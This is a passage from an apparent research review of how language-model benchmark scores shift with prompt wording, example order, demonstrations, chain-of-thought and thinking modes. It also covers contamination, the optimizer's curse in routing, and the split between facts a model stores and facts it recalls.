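In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to a question were more likely to be one right and one wrong when the wording differed than when it was the same. For Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, this happened on TruthfulQA in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA. It got only about 1% of questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

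The researchers also compared five attempts in five different wordings with five attempts in one wording. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one success by 1 to 10 points and lowered the chance of five successes by up to 11 points. Testers who compute pass@k usually sample one prompt repeatedly. These results suggest that they underestimate how many questions the model can get right at least once, and that testers who require every sample from one prompt to succeed overestimate how dependable the model is for people who phrase questions their own way.

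The main results contain some noise, even with greedy decoding. When the researchers repeated the GSM8K test with identical settings, only 1 to 2% of individual results changed. But each question was tested in several formulations, and a changed result on any of them alters the question's estimated accessibility. This happened for between 5.5% and 11.6% of questions, depending on the model. Some of the 20% of GSM8K questions that seem to depend on wording therefore reflect variation between runs instead.

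### Comparing models

None of this matters much for ranking models that are far apart. On each benchmark, accuracy and mean accessibility rank the models in almost the same order, with a Kendall's τ between 0.90 and 0.99 (1 means identical rankings). Accuracy and R also give similar rankings, with a τ between 0.83 and 0.93.

When two models have similar accuracy, the more accurate one sometimes has the smaller reliable share (R). This happened in 40 of the 164 pairs whose accuracies were within 3 points of each other, and the difference in R was statistically significant in 16 of those 40. On GSM8K, four models differed by less than 3 points in accuracy but by up to 11 points in R.

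Faghih and colleagues give most prominence to another result. They found 118 pairs of models with nearly equal mean accessibility, and in 53% of them, Access@5 and Reliable@5 favoured different models. This is less surprising than it looks. For any question, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to exactly twice the accessibility, because

1 − (1 − A)² + A² = 2A.

If two models have the same mean, the one that is ahead on Access@2 must be behind on Reliable@2 by the same amount. This link is weaker with five attempts, but it still makes opposite rankings likely when two means are close. How often the differences were large is a better measure of practical importance. In 11 of the 118 pairs, the models differed by more than 2 points on both measures, in opposite directions, and in 8 of those pairs both differences were statistically significant.

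Those few cases could matter to a buyer. GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly the same mean accessibility on BFCL. With five attempts per task, GPT-5.4-mini scored 9.6 points higher than Qwen-3 1.7B if all five had to succeed, but 6.8 points lower if one success was enough. Qwen-3 1.7B could do more of the tasks at least sometimes, but it needed an average of 1.92 attempts for each task it could do, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4-mini.

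This can be measured with no more prompts than one ordinary run. The researchers recalculated their results as if they had tested only half of the questions, each in two formulations. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this was enough to estimate every model's mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points nearly every time.

### What larger models and thinking change

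The researchers also looked at how R changes when models improve. The table gives average accuracy and R before and after moving to the next larger model in the same family, and before and after turning on thinking in six Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights.

| Benchmark | Larger model: accuracy | Larger model: R | Thinking: accuracy | Thinking: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 41.7 → 50.9% | 15.5 → 22.5% | 39.5 → 54.0% | 13.7 → 23.9% |
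| GSM8K | 88.0 → 94.6% | 67.7 → 81.0% | 89.6 → 92.9% | 70.5 → 78.3% |
| MATH-500 | 82.5 → 90.7% | 64.8 → 77.3% | 84.4 → 93.7% | 65.7 → 77.2% |
| MMLU | 67.2 → 75.3% | 47.0 → 56.1% | 70.1 → 67.1% | 51.6 → 40.6% |
| BFCL | 69.7 → 76.3% | 50.5 → 60.6% | 70.6 → 74.9% | 51.4 → 55.2% |

Larger models were more reliable on all five benchmarks. On GSM8K, R rose by 13 points while accuracy rose by less than 7, so much of the improvement came on questions that the smaller models could already answer in some wordings. A company that looked only at accuracy would underestimate the larger model's advantage.

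Thinking also raised R on every benchmark except MMLU, where R fell by 11 points although accuracy fell by only 3. The latent share rose slightly, from 86.3% to 89.5%. Thinking made 25% of the questions more accessible and 32% less accessible. The largest of the six models lost 7 points of accuracy and 23 points of R. Perhaps thinking leads these models to different conclusions when small details of the wording change. A fault in the test could also explain the drop in R. If long reasoning sometimes ran past the output limit, or ended without a letter the grader could extract, a model would fail under some wordings and not others.

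All of this evidence comes from models that are fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. The open ones had at most 32 billion weights, and the commercial ones ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. If the trend with size continues, the strongest current models should depend less on wording, but these results don't show how much less. The different wordings also came from a language model, and real users are likely to be vaguer and make more typos.

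### Whether one success reveals knowledge

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, gave a bolder interpretation. The team tested 13 models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, and treated the share of questions a model answered correctly in at least one wording as an approximate upper bound on its latent knowledge. This share was in some cases 30 points above ordinary accuracy, and the team concluded that the models had the missing knowledge but failed to retrieve it.

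Like BERT's any-prompt score on LAMA, this figure could understate knowledge, because untried wordings might succeed, or overstate it, because some successes may be lucky. Yin and colleagues controlled for luck by mixing false statements in with true ones, but these researchers had no such control. Luck is a bigger concern for TruthfulQA, where a question often has only a few plausible answers, than for GSM8K, where a model that can't solve a problem is unlikely to get the right number by chance.

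Their mismatch rate, which is easy to misread, is the share of questions where the published wording and the majority of wordings lead to different results. It reached 23%. On the two factual benchmarks, a response can be correct, incorrect or "not attempted", so a mismatch doesn't always involve a correct answer. Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model, got 0.0% of SimpleQA questions right both in the published wording and by majority vote, but it still had a mismatch rate of 9%. Rewording made it switch between wrong answers and no answer, and revealed no hidden knowledge.

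The researchers tried to recover hidden knowledge directly by asking seven models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then answer it with those paraphrases in view. Six models gave more correct answers, which the researchers took as evidence that the method partly closes the gap. But their breakdown of the responses suggests that most of the gain had a less interesting cause.

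| Model | Correct: before → after | Incorrect: before → after | Correct share of attempts: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8% | 50.0 → 50.2% | 44 → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4% | 25.5 → 18.9% | 45 → 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3% | 39.5 → 68.2% | 19 → 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8% | 39.2 → 54.0% | 9 → 10% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0% | 48.3 → 76.3% | 5 → 5% |

GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose by 3 points, and its share of wrong answers rose by 29. It had mostly stopped declining to answer, and a model that attempts more questions will get a few more right. GPT-4.1 provides the best evidence of recovered knowledge, because its share of correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no extra errors. But a gain that small on a subset of one benchmark is weak support for the general claim.

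### The best of many tries

Luck inflates the score of the best of several prompts, and it also affects systems that choose a different model for each question. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) examine the second case in *The Capability Frontier*.

Suppose that 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and a tester samples ten answers from each. Most models will get four, five or six right, but among 21, one or two will probably do much better by luck. On average, the best score will be 7.9 out of 10. A tester who used that score as an estimate would conclude that sending the question to the right model gives a 79% chance of success, when every model gives 50%. Economists and decision analysts call this kind of overestimate the optimizer's curse.

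The overestimate grows with the number of options and shrinks as the tester takes more samples of each. With independent samples, it eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. It disappears for questions that every model always gets right or always gets wrong, because scores on those questions don't vary by chance.

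Fowler and colleagues measured this bias using ten answers from each of 21 models to every question in 16 benchmarks. They corrected for it by extrapolating to an unlimited number of answers. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the correction lowered a perfect chooser's score from 53.6% to 49.1%. Averaged across the benchmarks, it lowered the score by only 0.6 points, from 89.4% to 88.8%. The bias was small because on most of these benchmarks at least one model almost always succeeded.

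Their headline claim, that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, is based instead on combining answers from 21 models. Each model answers every question ten times, and a perfect judge picks a right answer whenever there is one. Compared with the best single model on each benchmark, this reduces errors by an average of 82% and raises the average score from 82.4% to 95.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the score reaches 100% with just one answer from each model. But GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so 21 independent random guesses would include the right one 99.8% of the time, and a judge who could always pick it out would already know the answer. Most of the authors work at Martian, a company that sells model routing and so has a commercial interest in large gains from combining models.

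Access@k avoids the optimizer's curse because it estimates only the chance of at least one success. Like pass@k, though, it is useful only when someone can recognise the right answer.

### Contamination

A model may have seen the published wording of a question during training. This is called benchmark contamination, and it can happen when, for instance, someone posts test questions online with their answers. A model that has memorised a question may answer the published wording correctly but fail a paraphrase. Its score then overstates what it can do with questions of that kind, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

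If contamination were common, models should do better on published wordings than on paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports some results consistent with this. On GSM8K, released in 2021, all 13 models had lower average accuracy across all wordings than on the published wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA, which was released in 2024 and so has had less time to spread, no model dropped by more than 2.4 points.

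There are other explanations for this difference. Most of the models got fewer than 10% of SimpleQA questions right, so their scores had little room to fall, although GPT-4.1 dropped by only 0.9 points from 38.3%. Word problems are also longer than factual questions, so a rewrite has more chances to damage them.

The later study, which checked paraphrases more strictly, suggests that damaged rewrites caused some of the drop in scores. In the first study, the six Qwen-3 models without thinking scored an average of 5.4 points lower on GSM8K across all wordings than on the published wording. In the second, the gap for the same models was only 2.1 points. Memorised wordings can't easily explain why the gap shrank, because both studies tested the same models. Stricter checking could, though perhaps not fully, since the two studies didn't use identical sets of questions.

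Faghih and colleagues conclude in the later study that published wordings neither systematically help nor systematically hurt. They base this on finding that every benchmark has some questions where models succeed with the published wording and fail with most others, and some where the reverse happens. That doesn't rule out a small average advantage, and their own GSM8K results still contain one. But on MMLU, which is as old as GSM8K and very widely used, the Qwen-3 models scored about half a point lower with the published wording. If memorised wordings were generally inflating scores, one would expect to see it on MMLU.

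Paraphrase tests can't show conclusively whether a model is contaminated. A contaminated model can pass because a paraphrased word problem keeps all the numbers and usually the names, which may be enough to bring back a memorised answer. An uncontaminated model can fail because models may produce any fact more easily in words close to their training text. Calderon and colleagues base their test of encoding on this idea. Changing the numbers in a problem is a sharper test because it makes a memorised answer wrong. Their paper cites an earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, in which small changes of this kind moved scores considerably. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

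### Easy questions for the strongest models

Writing new questions and keeping them private avoids most of these difficulties and allows current models to be tested. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Google DeepMind, where most of the team works, has kept 432 of the prompts private to limit contamination, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

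The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on them. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five succeeded at least once on every family. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all four versions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

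A drop of this size can occur without any special weakness in the models. If a model has an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt, it will succeed on four attempts in a row only 89% of the time. The result still matters to anyone who runs a model unattended, because errors accumulate quickly even when the model fails on only 3% of simple steps.

The exam's variants can change the objects or the layout as well as the words, as Faisal notes, so a model may fail one because the task is slightly harder rather than because of the rewording. The researchers also kept only original prompts that at least one of five recent models failed at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where something is in a picture, caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra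 thinking helped much less with these errors than with text.

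## What examples and written-out steps in the prompt add

Rewording a question gives a model no new information, but adding demonstrations might. A model could perhaps learn the task from the right answers in eight solved examples. If it did, its lower score without examples was accurate, but if the examples only helped it use an ability it already had, that score understated what it could do.

### The order of the examples

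The order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's accuracy, although a model that learns a task from four examples should learn about the same thing in any order. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights label film reviews. Their prompts showed two positive and two negative example reviews in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

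Good orders of the examples didn't carry over between models. With the same order, a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion weights scored 88.7% and one of 0.8 billion scored 51.6%. The largest GPT-3's scores varied much less with order on film reviews, but they still varied on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that swapping just two examples could lower a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. They traced this instability to three biases:

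- Majority-label bias favours the label that appears most often in the demonstrations. With a single demonstration, the model often just repeats its label. On a test with 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.
- Recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
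- Common-token bias favours words that were frequent in the training text. On the 14-topic test, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test had equal numbers of each.

### Contextual calibration

If a prompt biases every answer in the same direction, a tester can measure the bias and remove it. Zhao and colleagues did this by replacing the test review with a string that has no content, such as "N/A", for which an unbiased model would give each label the same probability.

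Let p be the list of label probabilities for a real input. The corrected probabilities are

q = softmax(Wp + b),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The researchers set b to zero and made W a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each label's probability by its own weight. That weight is 1 divided by the label's probability for "N/A". The label with the highest value of p(label) / p(label for "N/A") therefore wins.

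In their example, the prompt contains "Subpar acting" (negative) and then "Beautiful film" (positive), and the model rates "N/A" as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Suppose it then rates a new review as 58% positive and 42% negative, which would normally make the answer "positive". The correction divides each score by the matching score for "N/A", giving 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the answer becomes "negative". A review now counts as positive only if the model rates it more than 61.8% positive.

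With four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on a news-topic test from 61.0% to 85.9%. Calibration uses no additional labelled examples, so the model must already have been able to separate most of the topics. On film reviews with eight demonstrations, the model already scored 95.6%, and calibration changed almost nothing.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found that calibration raised scores considerably, but the scores still varied widely with the order of the examples. Label effects also persist in newer small models. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five open models on whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained only one example, its label significantly affected the performance of most of the models.

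### Demonstrations with the wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) examined whether the answers in the demonstrations need to be right. They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points.

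When a task has only two possible labels, about half of the randomly chosen ones are still right, so the researchers also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. In three of four comparisons, these kept 92 to 100% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, the score dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no demonstrations.

Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. Listing only inputs or only labels, instead of pairs, removed most or all of the benefit.

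Min and colleagues conclude that the models they tested had mostly learned the tasks in pretraining, and that the demonstrations indicated the kind of input, the possible labels and the layout. That conclusion rests on average results, but one model lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences when the demonstrations had random labels.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, had already argued that examples often serve for "task location", or helping a model find a task it has already learned. They pointed out that a handful of sentence pairs can't teach anyone French. They then tried to match the effect of examples on French-to-English translation by writing better zero-shot prompts. The table gives two GPT-3 models' BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

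| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Introduces a "masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The larger model did better with no examples in either new format than with ten examples in OpenAI's format. In many of the original zero-shot failures, the model had continued with another French sentence or produced blanks instead of translating. These results cover only one task, and OpenAI's own scores with 64 examples were higher, at 36.4 and 38.3.

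The same argument applies to LAMA, the test of facts such as birthplaces. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the largest GPT-3 scored 23.5% with no demonstrations and 63.8% with eight. Eight facts about other people don't include Dante's birthplace, but they can show the model that the answer should be a city. Demonstrations can also bias the model toward the answers they contain. With four demonstrations, a smaller GPT-3 repeated one of the four answers in 50.2% of its predictions, though one of those answers was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.

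### Learning something new from the prompt

A few examples can teach a model a simple rule that contradicts what it learned before, though they can't teach it French. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations, marking positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive, but graded the model's answers against the correct labels. A model that ignores the examples should keep its normal score, while one that follows them should fall far below 50%.

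The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, fell as low as 31%. Smaller models hardly changed. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, which may be why Min and colleagues, whose largest model was GPT-3, saw so little effect from wrong labels.

Jerry Wei and colleagues attribute the ability to follow reversed labels to model size, but size can't be the whole explanation. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion weights, didn't follow them, while text-davinci-002, presumably about the same size, did. The researchers classify every GPT-3 model as "small" because of how it behaved, which makes the argument circular. Training matters too, since versions of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on instructions no longer fell below 50% accuracy.

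Small models still fail this test. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that they gave the reversed label for about 52% of film reviews, roughly the rate expected by chance. The paper's "semantic override rate" of exactly zero is uninformative, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

Longer prompts provide more evidence of learning. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with up to thousands of demonstrations on tasks such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model by an average of 36.8 points over five datasets. The software allowed only valid labels, so the model wasn't just learning the category names. The order of the demonstrations also mattered less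 in longer prompts, as shuffling 1,000 of them changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling 10.

Bertsch and colleagues suggest, however, that the model mainly looks up similar examples and copies their labels, so it may not have learned general rules. When they prevented distant demonstrations from influencing one another, performance barely fell. On the one dataset tested, two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, stopped improving fairly early, and some of their improvement came from producing fewer invalid labels.

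The prompt can also supply knowledge that no model has, and in that case a higher score is not evidence of hidden knowledge. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on material such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product. Without this material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the material in the prompt, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

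Examples in a prompt can therefore teach a model something new as well as bring out abilities it already has. To find out which has happened, a tester can scramble the labels. If most of the improvement remains, the examples weren't teaching the model the rule that connects inputs to labels.

### Asking for the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written-out reasoning steps to the examples in the prompt. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary prompt would give only the answer, 11. Their version first states that two cans of three make six balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11.

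The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. After the ordinary demonstration, it answered 27. After the demonstration with written-out steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Eight such demonstrations raised the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K, the set of maths word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models with far fewer than 100 billion weights didn't benefit. They wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored lower than without the demonstrations. The researchers also read the steps behind 50 correct answers from another large model, LaMDA, and found only two that faulty reasoning had reached by coincidence.

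Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the demonstrations weren't necessary. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. Their results for text-davinci-002, which include scores on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, separate the effect of examples from the effect of steps.

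| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, no steps | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples without steps | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Eight ordinary examples raised the MultiArith score by 16 points, while a five-word request raised it by 61. The request contains no arithmetic, and Kojima and colleagues take the result as a sign of capabilities "hidden" inside the models. The request helped only on problems that take several steps. It produced little or no gain on two sets of simpler arithmetic problems, and the score on a test of common sense fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

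Some of the reported gains from written-out steps come from fixing the format of the answer. One task asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each either flipped it or left it alone. Without steps, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many of its replies were not a usable yes or no. Ending the prompt with "The answer is" raised the score to 53.8%, and adding steps then raised it to 87.8%. About half of the apparent benefit of steps on this task therefore came from fixing the format. On MultiArith, the same ending raised the score without steps by only 5 points, so most of the gain there came from the steps.

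### BIG-Bench Hard and abilities that seemed absent

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of them in 2022 to make BIG-Bench Hard. They excluded tasks that were impractical to use and any on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. The remaining tasks seemed to be ones that models couldn't do.

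Suzgun and colleagues then tried prompts with written-out steps, and many of the scores rose. The clearest case is Web of Lies, where each person in a chain says whether the previous one is lying, and the model has to decide whether the last one tells the truth. With ordinary few-shot prompts, models of every size scored about 50%, the same as guessing. With written-out steps, accuracy rose with model size from about 45% to nearly 100%.

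Someone who saw only the first set of results could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that models lacked this ability and that making them larger wouldn't help. A flat line shows that larger models do no better with that prompt, but they may do better with another. The size at which an ability seems to appear suddenly can also depend on the prompt.

Wei and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning an "emergent" ability because writing out steps helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more. That threshold reflected how developers trained models in 2022. Faghih and colleagues tested much smaller Qwen-3 models, which their developer had trained to write out reasoning before answering, and found that doing so usually helped.

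High scores on BIG-Bench Hard don't always show reasoning, either. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a harder successor, points out that some of the original tasks have shortcuts. In one, the model has to name a shape from its drawing commands, and the answer is "triangle" whenever there are exactly three commands of a certain type.

### Revealing an ability or supplying computation

There are two ways to explain why steps help, and they disagree about whether the ability was there all along.

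On one account, writing out steps gives the model computation it otherwise lacks. A language model does a limited amount of processing before it produces each token. Reynolds and McDonell note that a test that takes the first token as the answer requires the model to solve the whole problem in a single pass through its network. If it can write "23 − 20 = 3" first, the next pass can start from the 3. Similarly, a person who can multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper may be unable to do it in their head, and it would be odd to call this a hidden talent for mental arithmetic. On this account, the low score was accurate and no capability was hidden, because the model with room to write is a more capable system.

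On the other account, writing out the steps reveals an ability the model already had. The request doesn't change the weights, and "Let's think step by step" contains no information about the problem being solved. The model must already have been able to do each step, choose a sensible order and stop at the right point. On this account, the earlier test hid the ability because it didn't let the model use it.

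Wei and colleagues ran two experiments to test why written-out steps help. In one, they prompted the model to write a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. It scored about the same as with no steps, and they concluded that extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. In the other, the model gave its answer first and the steps afterwards. This didn't help either, so the steps do more than bring up relevant knowledge.

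The experiment with dots is weaker evidence than it seems. Writing dots gives the model more processing, but every dot is the same, so the dots can't pass an intermediate result such as 3 to the next pass. The model also wasn't trained to use dots this way. The experiment rules out the idea that any extra text will do, but written steps may still help by storing intermediate results.

The two accounts are compatible, since the weights provide the skill for each step and the text provides the memory that connects the steps. The remaining disagreement is about what "the model" means. The ability was hidden if the term means the weights and whatever they can do when allowed to write out steps, but absent if it means a single pass through the network. The first meaning is more useful for predicting what people will get from a model, because nearly all users let it write. The second matters for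 tasks where the model has to answer immediately.

The help a tester can give must have some limit, or every ability would count as hidden. A sensible criterion is whether the help contains information about the solution. A general request for steps contains none, while demonstrations with steps contain some, which may explain part of their advantage in Kojima and colleagues' table. Much of that information seems to concern form, though. Min and colleagues describe an experiment by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh in which steps taken from a different problem lowered scores considerably, while steps with wrong equations lowered them less than expected. If a person guides the model through each step, some of the ability belongs to the person.

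### Models trained to think

A model trained to think writes out steps anyway, so asking for them should add little. OpenAI advises against doing so with its reasoning models, according to *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tests its thinking models without demonstrations because it found that the usual ones may lower their scores.

Wang and colleagues checked whether better demonstrations would help. They tested five open thinking models with up to 32 billion weights on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For each question, they took the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved ones and put them in the prompt with their full reasoning. Every model did worse with the demonstrations, and adding one lowered AIME scores by roughly 6 to 16 points, while adding three lowered them by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond,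 scores fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and 4 to 8 with three.

The models tended to treat a similar problem as the same problem. In one case, the question ruled out choosing three consecutive chairs. The demonstration had a rule against adjacent pairs, and the model wrongly applied a similar rule to the chairs. These demonstrations were complete records of another model's reasoning, so the losses may be smaller with short examples.

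Short examples can still help, particularly with weaker models. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests calculations with dates and clock times. Gemma-2-9B, an older open model, rose from 12.0% with no examples to 36.8% with two and 41.4% with eight. Without examples, a Llama model repeated the prompt instead of answering, but it scored 36.8% with two. OpenAI's small thinking model GPT-5-nano did best with two examples, at 76.6%, and fell to 67.8% with eight. Giving every model the same number of examples would therefore underestimate some of them.

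Even correct examples can lower a model's accuracy if they contain distractions. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant material to eight logic examples and shuffled their premises, without changing the reasoning or the answers. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell by 9.3% for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights and 4.9% for one with 72 billion. Newer large models stayed within about 2% of their normal scores.

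### What automatic prompt design still gains

Because the best prompt varies so much between models, researchers have tried to automate the search. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues had each model generate its own unlabelled test sentences, then chose the orders of prompt examples that gave the least lopsided or overconfident predictions on them. This improved scores by a relative average of 13% across 11 tasks, with the largest gains where the original prompts worked badly. One version of the method raised the score of a GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion weights from 74.5% to 81.1% on film reviews. The largest GPT-3 stayed at about 94% on that task, but improved from 71.2% to 75.0% at telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

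Wang and colleagues designed the Insight-to-Solve method for harder problems. The model compares a solved example with the new problem and writes down which parts of the strategy apply. It then solves the new problem using those notes, without seeing the example's solution. This raised the AIME 2025 score of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI didn't train to think at length, from 34.0% to 48.0%. The thinking model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points, less than one problem in a 30-problem competition. One likely reason for the difference is that the method makes GPT-4.1 plan and write more before it answers, which o1-mini already does.

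## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Unlike an arithmetic problem, the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" has no steps that a model can write out. If the model doesn't answer "Oasis", it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. An ordinary benchmark counts both cases as the same error.

Calderon and colleagues designed a benchmark called WikiProfile to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. It has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which most models have probably seen in training.

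### Testing storage and recall separately

Each fact links two names in the order they appear in its Wikipedia passage. One passage is about the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson.

To test encoding, the researchers give the model the part of the passage before the second name, typically about 100 words. In this example, that part gives the year and city the band formed in, names three founders who came from the band Friends Again, and stops at "along with bassist". A chat model might continue in another reasonable way, so another version keeps the same text but ends by asking for the bassist's name. Thinking is off in both versions.

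The knowledge test omits the passage and consists of four questions. Two are direct questions about the bassist, one in the passage's own words and one in casual language. The other two are reversed questions about which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

With a pass mark of 50%, a model encodes a fact if it passes either test with the passage, and knows the fact if it passes all four questions without it. This gives five profiles:

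- Direct recall: the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Recall failure: the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails both passage tests but knows the fact with thinking.

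Suppose a model can complete the passage about Oasis's first gig but can't name the band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. The profile is recall with thinking if the model can name the band after thinking, and recall failure if it still can't. A model that never stored the fact might still work out the answer from knowing that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club and Oasis a Manchester band, which would be inference without encoding.

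### What the models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for seven of them.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
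| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts directly, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% and 12%, respectively. By this measure, most of the strongest models' errors on these facts are failures of recall.

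Larger models in the Gemma 3 family stored more facts and directly recalled a larger share of the facts they stored: about 6% for the 1B model, 24% for the 4B model and 47% for the 27B model. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that making a model larger doesn't necessarily improve its access to what it stores, because recall failures rose from 13% to 32% between the smallest and largest models while encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%. But recall failures can rise even when access improves, since a model that stores more facts has more facts it can fail to recall.

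### Rare facts

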